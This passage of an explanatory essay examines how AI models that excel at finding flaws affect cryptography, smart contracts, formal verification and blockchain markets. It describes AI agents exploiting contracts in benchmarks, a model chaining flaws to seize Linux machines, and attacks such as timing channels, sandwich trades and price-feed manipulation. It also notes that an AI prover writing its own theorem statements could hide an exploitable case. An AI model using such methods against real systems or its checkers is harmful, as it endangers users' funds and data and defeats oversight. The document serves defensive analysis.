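The December warning counts against the second view, but "weaker than we thought" could describe a wide range of weaknesses. The best known general attack on an elliptic curve takes about the square root of the number of points on it, or $2^{128}$ operations for a 256-bit curve such as P-256 and $2^{192}$ for a 384-bit one such as P-384. If, for illustration, a new method needed only the cube root, breaking P-256 would take about $2^{85}$ operations and breaking P-384 about $2^{128}$. A billion machines each doing a billion operations a second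 would need more than a year for each P-256 key, so a state might attack a few valuable ones, while P-384 would be about as strong as P-256 was supposed to be. This would fit both US statements and the NSA's interim advice. A much smaller improvement might fit them too, if the NSA was being cautious.

AI models can find a fast algorithm for the mathematical problems behind encryption only if one exists. Their success on other famous problems therefore doesn't show that they will solve these, although some people argue that it does. If factoring really is hard for ordinary computers, even a participant a thousand times better at mathematics will not factor large numbers quickly on one. In auctions, by contrast, a better predictor can nearly always gain something from a predictable opponent. Better mathematicians may also strengthen the case for a system, as Anthropic's other three lattice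 papers did for unstructured lattices.

A long run of failed AI attacks would be reassuring only if outsiders knew how much effort went into the attacks. Companies have more reason to announce successes than failures, and they may have good reason to withhold a success against a system in use. The CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put into each.

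A company could demonstrate an attack on elliptic curves without revealing its method. Outsiders could choose random problems on a curve somewhat larger than anyone has publicly broken, and the company could publish the answers, which anyone could verify in moments. By repeating the test on larger curves, the outsiders could also learn roughly how the computation the attack needs grows with curve size, and so learn more about P-256 than they can from the advisory. But the demonstration would confirm to other attackers that such an attack exists.

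### Hybrids and larger keys

The CIRG recommends hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. In a hybrid key exchange, two computers run both schemes, obtain a secret from each, and hash the secrets together to make the key that encrypts their messages. An attacker has to break both schemes to learn the key. The most common pairing on the web is Curve25519 with ML-KEM. About 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, usually in such a pair.

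If Curve25519 has become weak, this hybrid is only as strong as ML-KEM, though that is still better than using the curve alone. The NSA used to recommend against hybrids but now allows this one, which Valsorda takes as a sign of how urgently the agency wants people to move.

The value of a hybrid also depends on whether its parts would fail for the same reason. If each scheme has a 10 per cent chance of being broken within twenty years and the two risks are independent, the chance that both are broken is 1 per cent. If the main risk is an AI system that finds attacks on structured problems generally, that chance could be close to 10 per cent. Choosing unrelated problems protects against a discovery about one of them, but less well against such a system. Pairing a structured scheme with one that has little structure is therefore safer than pairing two structured schemes from different branches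 of mathematics.

Older systems have been kept secure by making their keys larger. According to Mozilla, the smallest acceptable RSA key rose from 512 bits in the early days of web encryption to 1,024 in 2012 and 2,048 in 2014. Using larger keys works while the computation needed for an attack grows exponentially with key size, as it still does for HAWK. It fails against an attack that runs in polynomial time. If the computation grows as the cube of the key length, for example, doubling the key length only multiplies it by eight. Even when larger keys work, they take more space and time, and for HAWK this removed the reason for using it.

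### Signatures that need only a hash function

Some signature schemes avoid structured problems altogether. Leslie Lamport described the basic idea in the 1970s. Suppose Ines wants to be able to sign "yes" or "no". She picks two long random strings and publishes the hash of each. To sign "yes", she reveals the first string, and anyone can check that its hash matches the first one she published. Nobody else can sign "no" in her name without finding an input that produces the second hash.

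To sign a longer message, Ines hashes it to 256 bits and uses a separate pair of strings for each bit. If the strings and hashes are 32 bytes each, her public key is 16 kilobytes and her signature is 8 kilobytes, while a common elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes. She can safely use each key only once, because signing a second message would reveal more of the strings and might let Ruth combine them into a forgery. Modern versions have smaller signatures and link many one-time keys together, but they are still bulky. Some also require the signer to keep a reliable record of which keys she has used.

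These drawbacks are easiest to accept for software updates, because a manufacturer signs them rarely and a device may need to trust them for decades. An NSA presentation by Stern (2026) lists two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware (the basic software built into a device).

Hash functions cannot replace everything that public-key cryptography does. If AI undermined all the known math problems behind public-key cryptography but left hashes and shared-key ciphers intact, people could still sign messages and encrypt them under keys they already shared. But two strangers would no longer have a practical way to agree on a key over a public network. They would have to meet, use a courier or trust an intermediary.

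### Replacing an algorithm in time

Cryptographers call a system "agile" if its operators can replace an algorithm without rebuilding the rest. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA wants new equipment to be agile, with spare memory and processing power for algorithms that need more of both. It warns that some devices check updates with hardware that nobody can change after purchase, so their owners may have to replace the whole device.

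Agility helps only if both sides of a connection make the change. Firefox has supported post-quantum encryption since October 2024, but Mozilla reports that only 52 per cent of the secure connections Firefox starts use it, because many websites do not support it. Replacing signatures is harder, because as long as a browser accepts certificates signed with the old algorithm, an attacker who can forge one can impersonate even a website that has switched. As Valsorda points out, authentication therefore becomes secure only once no vulnerable root of trust remains. In early December, no publicly trusted certificate authority was issuing post-quantum certificates.

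Making an algorithm easy to replace also makes it easier for a dishonest operator, or an intruder with the operator's credentials, to install a weaker one. And an operator can replace an algorithm in time only if she learns of the attack before someone uses it. The companies that made the discoveries behind the December warning chose to tell the government. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, wants AI companies to guard their models like national security assets, since a thief might use one to find such attacks and keep them secret.

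Even an early warning that an encryption scheme will fail can come too late. Once the scheme fails, every message that somebody has already copied becomes readable, and re-encrypting the originals does not protect the copies. With a broken signature scheme, people can stop accepting its signatures, which makes new forgeries harmless.

Suppose a hospital's messages must stay secret for 20 years, the hospital needs 5 years to change its encryption, and a practical attack arrives in 10. The hospital will finish changing 5 years before the attack, but anyone who recorded its messages during the first 5 years can read them in year 10, which is 10 to 15 years too soon. To be safe, the hospital would have needed to finish changing at least 20 years before the attack.

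Many systems use fresh keys for every connection, so someone who steals a server's long-term key cannot read recordings of earlier connections. This gives less protection against an attacker with a new algorithm, because each recording contains the public values from which the attacker can calculate that connection's key. The attacker must still repeat at least part of the calculation for each connection, so an attack that required a lot of computation would force them to choose their targets.

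People who fear that somebody has copied their messages can still limit the damage by changing any passwords the messages contained and cancelling old access codes, but they can't change a diagnosis or the name of an informant.

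## When the running system differs from the one that was proved safe

A cipher can be sound while the program that implements it is faulty. Before Mythos Preview attacked HAWK and the shortened AES, it had found weaknesses in several major cryptographic libraries, which are shared code that many programs use to encrypt data. Anthropic distinguishes these findings from the later attacks because the library weaknesses came from programmers' mistakes, not from the mathematics of the algorithms.

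Bad code is only one way a running system can differ from the one in the proof. The office thermostat could differ in four ways. The program might take the average when somebody leaves an entry blank, although the specification calls for the median. The specification might not cover people who submit twice. Ruth might count Ines's button presses and work out her number. The building manager might have a master control that overrides the vote.

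### Code that departs from the specification

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money without anyone approving each payment. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, used AI agents to look for flaws in them. One contract shared part of every transaction among the holders of its token. Its developers had added a public function that let users estimate their rewards. They meant it to be read-only but left out the keyword that makes it so, and each call also credited the caller with extra tokens. In a simulation, an agent called the function repeatedly, sold the tokens and made about $2,500.

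Proving that the reward formula was fair would not have revealed this, but a proof about the code would have, provided somebody had written down the requirement that asking for an estimate changes nobody's balance.

### A specification that omits what matters

The WPA2 security standard protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure who the other is. Separate work had proved the encryption secure as long as no packet number repeats under the same key.

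In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack that contradicted neither proof:

1. The device receives the third message, installs the key and starts numbering its encrypted packets.
2. The attacker blocks the device's reply, so the access point sends the third message again, as the standard requires.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and restarts the numbering.

Packets with the same number now use the same stream of key bits. Ruth exploited this mistake when Ines encrypted bids of 10 and 14 with one key. Depending on the network's settings, the attacker could read packets or forge them.

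The key stayed secret, so the handshake theorem was still true. The encryption theorem was also true, but its condition no longer held. The model behind the handshake proof did not cover when or how often a device installs the key. The vulnerable devices were following the standard, so careless programming was not to blame. Windows and Apple's iOS violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message, which protected them from the basic version of the attack.

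### Physical and timing channels

Suppose a door lock compares a four-digit PIN with the correct one digit by digit and stops at the first mismatch. It meets its specification, since it accepts the right PIN and rejects all others. But a guess with a correct first digit takes slightly longer to fail, so a thief who can time the lock precisely can find the digits one at a time. He needs at most 40 guesses, rather than the 10,000 he could need if he learned only whether each guess was right.

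David Brumley and Dan Boneh showed in 2003 that this sort of attack works over a network. The web server they attacked used OpenSSL, a popular cryptographic library, and gave only correct answers, but they recovered its private key by measuring how long it took to answer messages they had chosen.

Noise slows such an attacker down but doesn't stop him. If a correct digit adds one microsecond and network delays vary randomly by about 100 microseconds, the average of a million measurements varies by only 0.1 microseconds, and a program can take that many. Programmers can remove the timing channel by making the code take the same time whatever the secret is, which makes it somewhat slower, but power consumption and electromagnetic signals may still reveal something.

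### People with override powers

A contract can also become unsafe without any change to its code. Ethereum charges a fee, called gas, for each operation a contract performs, and some contracts rely on those fees for their safety. For example, a contract might send money before updating its records, but attach too little gas for the recipient to call it back in the meantime.

The people who maintain Ethereum can change its fees. In November 2026 they were testing an upgrade named Glamsterdam. ChainSecurity, an outside audit firm, ran tests and found that the new fees would make a few projects vulnerable. Although everyone involved was acting in good faith, the fees would break invariants, meaning facts that the projects' developers had assumed would always hold. Van der Wijden (2026), in *EIP-8037/EIP-8038 Glamsterdam*, reports that Ethereum's developers delayed the upgrade as a result.

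Thieves can take over such powers too. *Vitalik Says AI Formal Verification Can Harden Crypto* describes an April 2026 attack on Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency finance project. Attackers linked to North Korea compromised internal systems used by another company, LayerZero Labs, and drained tokens worth 292 million dollars. A proof about a contract helps little when the contract correctly executes an instruction from a compromised machine.

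### Why a better searcher changes the odds

Suppose a system has 100 components, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of containing an exploitable flaw. The chance that at least one flaw exists is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

A flaw may exist without anyone finding it. If a searcher who examines a flawed component recognises the flaw with probability $q$, she finds at least one flaw with probability $1-(1-0.01q)^{100}$.

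| Chance of recognising a flaw | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 100% | 63% |

If everyone who examines the system resembles the searcher in the top row, it may run for years without an incident. That record reflects the searchers as much as the system, so it loses most of its value as evidence once someone like the searcher in the third row examines the system.

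A defender can use the same ability to find and repair flaws before release. If she removes 90 per cent of them, the chance that any remain falls to about 10 per cent. An attacker with an identical tool may then find nothing, because he misses the same flaws she did, but one with a better tool may find most of what is left.

Real components are not independent. If 100 components each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw would be 63 per cent. If all 100 rely on one library with a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance of trouble is only 1 per cent, but a flaw affects all of them. A good searcher profits from this. On one of Xiao and colleagues' test problems, GPT-5 took 1.12 million dollars in simulated funds, while Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.5 million by attacking many other contracts affected by the same flaw.

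The calculation also leaves out flaws that arise only when components are combined, like the one between WPA2's handshake and its encryption. A hundred components form 4,950 pairs in which such a flaw could occur. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report nearly a dozen cases in which the model took full control of a Linux machine by chaining two, three or four flaws, when a single flaw would often have achieved little.

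### What AI systems have found

Smart contracts are useful for measuring this ability because the severity of a flaw can be measured by the money an attacker could withdraw. Xiao and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and ran the attacks on simulated blockchains. With eight attempts each, ten models together exploited 207 contracts, or 51 per cent. Some of those thefts might have been in a model's training data, so the researchers also looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the data ended. Three models together exploited 56 per cent of these, for up to 4.6 million dollars, although two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the money.

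Every contract in the benchmark had a flaw, which makes the task easier than a real search. The researchers therefore also gave two models 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, and each model found two new flaws. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and the two attacks would have brought in $3,694, a tiny profit. The search cost $1,738 per flaw found, which puts a figure on how much protection a contract gets from obscurity. A contract holding a few hundred dollars was hardly worth attacking, while one holding a million was. That cost is also falling, since the number of tokens (pieces of text) that Claude models needed for a successful attack fell by about two thirds in under six months. Human attackers were searching too, and one used a flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it.

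OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a second benchmark, built with the investment firm Paradigm. It separately tests how well models find, repair and exploit flaws in a contract's code. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited the most flaws, 72 per cent, and repaired 41.5 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 found the most, 45.6 per cent. A Paradigm partner, quoted in Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*, said that the top models exploited under 20 per cent when the project began.

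The scores are approximate. The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the roughly 120 flaws in the benchmark and found at least four labelled high severity that nobody could exploit in practice. But *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports the benchmark's main conclusion, that agents find it harder to discover flaws than to repair or exploit them. Discovery is the skill that $q$ measures in the table above.

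Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was much better at finding vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program's code and a short request to find a vulnerability, and ran many copies in parallel on different files. They report thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. They also report weaknesses in how the most popular cryptography libraries implement the protocols that protect web traffic and remote logins. Some of these would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages, even though the protocols themselves were sound.

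An AI model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and the thousand runs together cost just under $20,000. The model also turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks 181 times, in a test where its predecessor had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

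These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and outsiders could check little when it published them because developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws. Some independent support comes from security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Anthropic also published hashes of unreleased reports, as Ines did with her sealed bid, so it can later show that it had them in April.

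Many of the library weaknesses are logic bugs, in which the program does something its specification forbids without crashing or accessing the wrong memory. Older automatic tools rarely notice such bugs because they feed a program random inputs and watch for crashes. Carlini and colleagues say the model can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. If so, it can search directly for differences between the two, even where nobody has written down a specification. But its reports of logic bugs are harder to confirm because there is no crash to serve as evidence.

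### Defenders with the same tools

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces extended access to Mythos Preview's successor and a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Smart contract developers can run SCONE-bench's agent on their own code before deploying it.

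Finding flaws now takes less work than dealing with them. People have to confirm each report, a maintainer has to write a repair, and users have to install it. Publishing the repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview choose 40 known Linux flaws from a list of 100 and write an attack for each, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. One attempt took half a day and cost under $1,000. A user who installs updates once a month is exposed for most of that month.

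The researchers expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from earlier testing tools, but warn that attackers may gain more in the short term. The long-run benefit depends on someone being available to repair the flaws. Xiao and colleagues could not reach the developers of either contract in which their agents found new flaws. The users of one were lucky that an anonymous volunteer withdrew the money at risk and returned it to its owners.

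Some defences hold even when a flaw exists. After several thousand scans, Mythos Preview had found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the system's layered protections kept it from turning any of them into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues distinguish protections that block an attack from those that only make it tedious, which lose much of their value against a program that does not tire.

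### Where formal verification has worked

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets its specification. Two projects showed that it can completely remove the gap between specification and code in software people use.

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of a system that controls access to memory and hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years and exposed 144 defects that earlier testing had missed. The proof took the compiler, some assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware for granted. Later proofs covered the compiled machine code and showed that the kernel can keep one program's data secret from another, though not against timing channels.

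Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine code. He proved that if the source program has a well-defined meaning, the machine code preserves it.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers by compiling randomly generated programs with several compilers and comparing the results. Any disagreement meant at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs over three years. CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end and in an incomplete description of the processor. They found none in its optimising stages, where the other compilers had many. After Leroy's team repaired the errors, the researchers found no further program that CompCert translated wrongly in about six years of computer time.

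Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017 in three verified distributed systems, which keep data consistent across several machines. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the systems to the network and disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong answers.

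So the proofs held, and the bugs were at the boundaries of what they covered. In the example with 100 components, perfect proofs for 90 of them reduce the chance of a flaw from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, but a superior searcher can read the list of what the developers proved and spend all her time on the other ten.

### Buterin's case for proving whole programs

Verifying a small kernel took twenty person-years, which explains why few developers verified anything. AI systems are reducing the work required. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers turn a published standard into a formal specification and, with the help of AI agents, prove that new code in the company's cryptographic library meets it. *CatCrypt* (Spitters, 2026) presents computer-checked security proofs for 172 cryptographic constructions, 110 of them linked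 to code in the programming language Rust.

People do not have to trust the AI that writes such a proof. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) points out that Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every step, rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. A weak verifier can therefore accept work from a much stronger prover, as Ines did when she checked the contractor's matrix. The verifier still has to trust the kernel and the tools that translate Rust into Lean.

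Trying to prove code correct can also be a good way to find bugs. At Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, leading models often missed bugs when reviewing code but found them when asked to prove it correct, according to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026). This is one company's experience, without published figures, but it makes sense because a reviewer can skip a faulty line that looks harmless, while a prover can't complete the proof with that line in place.

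Buterin concludes that AI will help defenders more than attackers. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* quotes him arguing in September 2026 that if AI can prove theorems as hard as Fermat's Last Theorem, it can also prove that even a very complicated program is secure. He thinks teams should now verify entire programs, not only the parts they consider critical. In May, *Vitalik Says AI Formal Verification Can Harden Crypto* reported that he recommended keeping the verified core as small as possible and accepting more risk in the code around it. The two positions are compatible if developers keep the core small and verify the rest as well, but the September position is much more ambitious.

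A program can be proved secure only if it is secure, so for most existing software the first result would be a long list of repairs. The comparison with Fermat's theorem also obscures how hard it is to define "secure", a difficulty Buterin himself raises. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2, so anyone who reads it knows what a proof would establish. "Secure" covers forged messages, leaked keys, compromised servers and more, and Buterin says that a definition can run to over a thousand lines and still miss something important. WPA2's designers would have needed a line about reinstalling keys, which nobody thought of for more than a decade.

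AI provers therefore make the code much less likely to depart from its specification, but they help less with requirements the specification omits. A model can suggest missing requirements, and a good one may find more than people would. But no theorem shows that a list of requirements is complete.

### Who checks the statement

Anthropic's lattice papers of November 2026 raise the same problem in pure mathematics, since only AI models had compared the papers with the formal statements that Lean checked. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), three independent researchers reviewed the lattice attack before publication and judged it impractical. Estimating the resources an attack would need takes much less time than checking its proof line by line, so their review did not settle whether the formal statements match the papers.

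Suppose somebody formalises the theorem that no permitted bid in a second-price auction earns more than an honest one, but mistakenly defines "permitted" to allow only the honest bid. Lean accepts the proof because the statement is true, but the theorem is useless to a bidder because it compares the honest bid only with itself. Similarly, a paper about a fast algorithm could define running time in a way that leaves out a slow step.

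A zkSecurity researcher who formalised a cryptographic paper with AI tools said the only possible room for error was a mismatch between the Lean statements and the paper. He had compared the two by reading them, and wrote that he would need to run examples to be completely sure. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project in which the same models produced the theorem statements, key definitions and proofs under human supervision. A model that misunderstands a term when writing a definition may misunderstand it in the same way when checking the definition against the paper.

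One easy test is to break the mechanism deliberately. Checkers can change the auction so that the winner pays her own bid, which should make the theorem false, and then try to prove it again. With the faulty definition the proof still succeeds, which exposes the error. A test that takes more work is to have someone who has seen only the paper write the formal statement afresh, and then prove the two versions equivalent. Checkers can also try to show that a known attack counts as an attack under the definitions.

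These tests matter more when the prover has something to gain. A correct kernel will reject a superior participant's false proof, but if she also writes the statement to be proved, she can choose a true one that sounds right and omits the case she means to exploit.

### What an assessor should ask

An assessor told that a system is "formally verified" can start by listing what the proof assumes. The list will normally include the proof checker, any translation tools, the hardware, and the code that connects the verified part to everything else. Careful authors provide such a list themselves. *Formally Verified Security for PQ-DAS / leanDA*, a post about a scheme for checking that blockchain data is available, has a disclaimer that its Lean proof concerns an abstract scheme and cannot replace an audit of any real implementation. The assessor can then ask whether anyone has tested each item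 on the list, since Yang, Fonseca and their colleagues found their bugs in such items. She should also confirm that the version in use is the one that was proved, because a single later edit can void the guarantee.

She should then find out who wrote the specification and who has read it. If the developers wrote it, it probably covers only the dangers they had already thought of. An outsider paid for finding harmful behaviour that the specification allows has a better reason to look for dangers they missed. If the specification is too long for anyone to have read in full, the proof may still be worth having, but nobody knows exactly what it guarantees.

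A limit on withdrawals caps the loss from an unforeseen flaw, but it also annoys honest users who need a large sum quickly. When less money is at stake, searching for flaws is also less profitable, though this protects little if thousands of contracts share the same code. Somebody may need the power to stop the system, which brings back the risk that Kelp DAO's users suffered, but if nobody can stop or change a contract, nobody can repair it. Developers sometimes compromise by delaying changes for, say, seven days. Users who dislike a change then have time to withdraw their money, but when the change is a repair, an attacker who reads the announcement has the same seven days to exploit the flaw.

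## Judging the blockchains and markets that AI agents already use

AI agents already trade on blockchains, bid for advertising space and negotiate contracts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart has deployed agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. The five questions reveal a different weakness in each institution. Everything on a blockchain depends on signatures and code. Earlier sections covered those, so the table gives the weakest of the other conditions.

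| Institution | Promise | Weakest condition | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-stake consensus | Confirmed payments stay confirmed | Holders of two thirds of the deposits follow the rules | Blocks stop becoming final, or two conflicting blocks both do |
| Ethereum's fee auction | Users can state their true value, and block producers gain nothing by cheating | Producers care only about fees in the current block | Private payments for inclusion, or trades placed just before and after a user's |
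| Lending against a reported price | Every loan has enough collateral | Moving the price costs more than it lets someone borrow | A thinly traded token jumps, and large loans against it follow |
| Token voting | Decisions serve the people with a stake in the project | Nobody buys or borrows votes | Voting power appears just before a vote and leaves just after |
| Quadratic funding | Shared projects get the efficient amount of money | Each donor is a separate person acting alone | Many similar small donations reach one project |
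| Advertising auctions | Space goes to the advertiser who values it most | Bidders predict one another about equally well, and the operator is honest | One bidder keeps winning by a hair |
| Bargaining between agents | Both sides gain from a deal | The agents are about equally good and respect their limits | The same item sells at different prices depending on the agent |

### Proof of stake

On a proof-of-stake blockchain such as Ethereum, a validator's vote on new blocks counts in proportion to its deposit, so it gains nothing by splitting the deposit among several names. Roughly speaking, a block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the deposits have voted for it.

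Two conflicting blocks cannot both become final while dishonest validators hold less than a third of the deposits, however cleverly they plan or coordinate. Each block needs votes from at least two thirds of the deposits, so the owners of at least a third (⅔ + ⅔ − 1 = ⅓) would have to vote for both, which honest validators never do. Validators with more than a third can also stop blocks from becoming final by refusing to vote.

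The theorem assumes that most validators are honest, and the penalties give them a reason to be. Under a design that Buterin and Virgil Griffith published in 2017, anyone can use a validator's signatures to prove that it cast contradictory votes, and the protocol then destroys some of its deposit. On Ethereum, the share destroyed is about three times the share of all deposits caught offending in the same period. A lone offender loses little, but validators holding a third of all deposits would lose everything if they offended together. With 30 million ETH on deposit, reversing a final block would cost the attackers at least 10 million ETH.

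Much of what validators do falls outside these penalties, because no signature proves that a validator ignored somebody's transaction or delayed a block on purpose. For ordinary votes, a validator earns a reward when her vote matches what the majority settles on. Honest voting is a Nash equilibrium because it earns the reward when the others vote honestly, but it is open to bribery just as SchellingCoin was. The penalties also apply only if someone records the evidence on the chain. Attackers with two thirds of the deposits could leave it out, and the honest minority would then have to persuade users to move to another version of the ledger, with no theorem to guarantee that they would succeed.

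A superior participant needs deposits to outvote the others, but she may not need to own them. She could steal validators' keys or exploit a flaw in a program that many of them run. In May 2023, without any attack, Ethereum twice stopped finalizing blocks, for about 25 minutes and then for more than an hour, because faults in widely used programs overloaded many validators at once. An assessor should therefore count independent programs and operators instead of validators. If 40 per cent of deposits depend on one program, a single flaw in it is enough to exceed the limit of one third.

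### How EIP-1559 sets fees

Users compete for the limited room in each Ethereum block. Until August 2021 they did so in a first-price auction and had to guess one another's bids. Its replacement, EIP-1559, sets a base fee for each unit of gas. If the last block used $g$ units, the target is $T$ and the base fee was $b$, the next base fee is

$$b'=b\left(1+\frac18\cdot\frac{g-T}{T}\right).$$

A block can hold $2T$, so a full block raises the base fee by an eighth and an empty one lowers it by an eighth. Ethereum destroys the base fee. Users may add a tip, which goes to the validator who produces the block.

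Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, proved three results about this mechanism. First, while the block has room for everyone willing to pay the base fee, the mechanism works like a posted price, and a user does best to state her true value as her limit and add a small tip, provided that other users don't bid more than their transactions are worth to them. Second, a producer who cares only about fees in the current block does best to follow the intended rule, and loses money on fake transactions because he must pay the base fee on them. Third, no private agreement can make the producer and the users jointly better off.

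The last result depends on destroying the base fee. Suppose the fee is 10 and Ines's transaction is worth 7 to her. If the producer kept the fee, he could include her transaction and secretly return 5, so she would gain 2 and he would gain 5. But since Ethereum destroys the 10, including it would cost the two of them 10 for a benefit of 7.

The guarantee for users no longer holds when demand jumps. If the base fee is 10 and more users are willing to pay 20 than the block can fit, they compete through tips. That brings back the first-price auction, where whoever best predicts the others' tips has the advantage. The base fee needs six full blocks, or 72 seconds, to double to 20.

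No redesign can close this gap completely. Hao Chung and Elaine Shi (2021) proved in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* that when blocks have a finite size, no mechanism that ever confirms a transaction, even a randomized one, can be both truthful for users and proof against a side deal between the producer and a single user. Roughgarden's alternative design, for example, fixes the tip in the rules, which makes honest bidding a dominant strategy for users even when demand jumps. But a user whose transaction is worth 30 can then pay the producer privately to include hers instead of one worth 21.

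The guarantee for producers holds only if they are short-sighted. *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) considers a producer who leaves blocks empty to push the base fee down, then collects larger tips. This can be profitable even for someone who produces fewer than half of the blocks. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) proves that under EIP-1559 a producer can also profit by running his own fee scheme outside the blockchain. For example, he might announce that he will include only users who pay him another 8. A user whose transaction is worth 30 would rather pay than miss the block. Roughgarden's result about side deals still holds, because this scheme moves money from users to the producer without increasing their joint gain.

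People can sometimes hurt others without losing anything themselves, as Ruth did when she bid 9.99 for the parking space. *Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (Zhang, Park and Wu, 2026) proposes mechanisms in which anyone who hurts an honest participant also loses something. It proves that when a single producer runs the auction, no mechanism can combine truthful users, an honest producer, positive revenue for the producer and this protection against a producer who teams up with a user. Any three of these are possible. All four are possible if a committee computes the auction jointly, much as the three colleagues averaged their secret temperatures, provided that the rule uses randomness and fewer than half of the committee are dishonest.

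### Profit from ordering transactions

Producers also choose the order of transactions, and this can earn them more than the fees. Suppose an exchange contract holds 1,000 X coins and 1,000 Y coins and sets prices so that the product of the two amounts stays at 1,000,000. Tom pays in 100 X. The contract must keep 1,000,000 / 1,100 = 909.1 Y, so he receives 90.9 Y.

Ruth sees Tom's order before it takes effect and gets hers placed first. She pays 100 X and receives the 90.9 Y that Tom would have received, which leaves him with 75.8 Y for the same payment. Ruth then sells her Y for 118 X. She has made 18 X at almost no risk, and Tom has lost a sixth of his purchase. Traders call this a sandwich attack.

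Tom can protect himself by stating the least he will accept. If he insists on 90 Y, nobody can take more than 0.9 from him, however fast or clever they are. But his order will also fail more often when ordinary trading moves the price.

Many validators now sell the right to arrange their blocks to specialist firms, and programs compete to find profitable orderings. In 2023 Maryam Bahrani, Pranav Garimidi and Roughgarden proved that when block producers have their own stake in how transactions are ordered, no useful fee mechanism can make honesty best for both users and producers. Attacks that place trades on either side of a victim's are at least easy to see afterwards, because the trades are in the public record.

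### Mango Markets

Contracts that lend money against collateral rely on a price feed to value the collateral. The feed reports prices from exchanges.

Mango Markets, a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain, lost about 110 million dollars through its price feed in October 2022. Avraham Eisenberg put roughly 5 million dollars into each of two accounts. One account sold the other a contract on the future price of some 480 million MNGO, Mango's own thinly traded token, at about 4 cents each. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied the feed's prices. The price briefly reached 91 cents, giving the buying account a paper profit of more than 400 million dollars. Mango accepted this profit as collateral, and he borrowed most of the other customers' deposits before the price collapsed.

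The contract ran as written, and Eisenberg said publicly that he had used it as designed. Proving the code correct would not have helped, because the specification treated the reported price as the true value.

Mango's token holders voted for a settlement in which Eisenberg returned about 67 million dollars and kept the rest, and they agreed not to file a criminal complaint against him. The settlement did not bind prosecutors, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the convictions in May 2025. He found that prosecutors had brought the two commodities charges in the wrong district, and that the wire fraud evidence did not show that Eisenberg had told Mango anything false. The case therefore left open whether such a trade is a crime, and other lenders can't rely on the courts to recover their money.

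An auditor can check for this weakness by comparing the cost of holding the price up long enough for the feed to report it with the extra borrowing that the higher price would allow. Averaging prices over several hours raises that cost but makes the contract react late to a real crash. A cap on loans against thinly traded tokens is safer, though it makes the service less useful to honest holders of those tokens.

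### Token voting and quadratic funding

Many blockchain projects give each token one vote. A voter gains nothing by using extra names, but she can buy or borrow tokens. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about a billion dollars for a single transaction and used it to acquire more than two thirds of the votes in a project called Beanstalk. The attacker passed a proposal to take the project's funds, then repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about 182 million dollars. Requiring voters to hold tokens for some days beforehand would stop this attack, but holders could still rent out their votes for longer periods.

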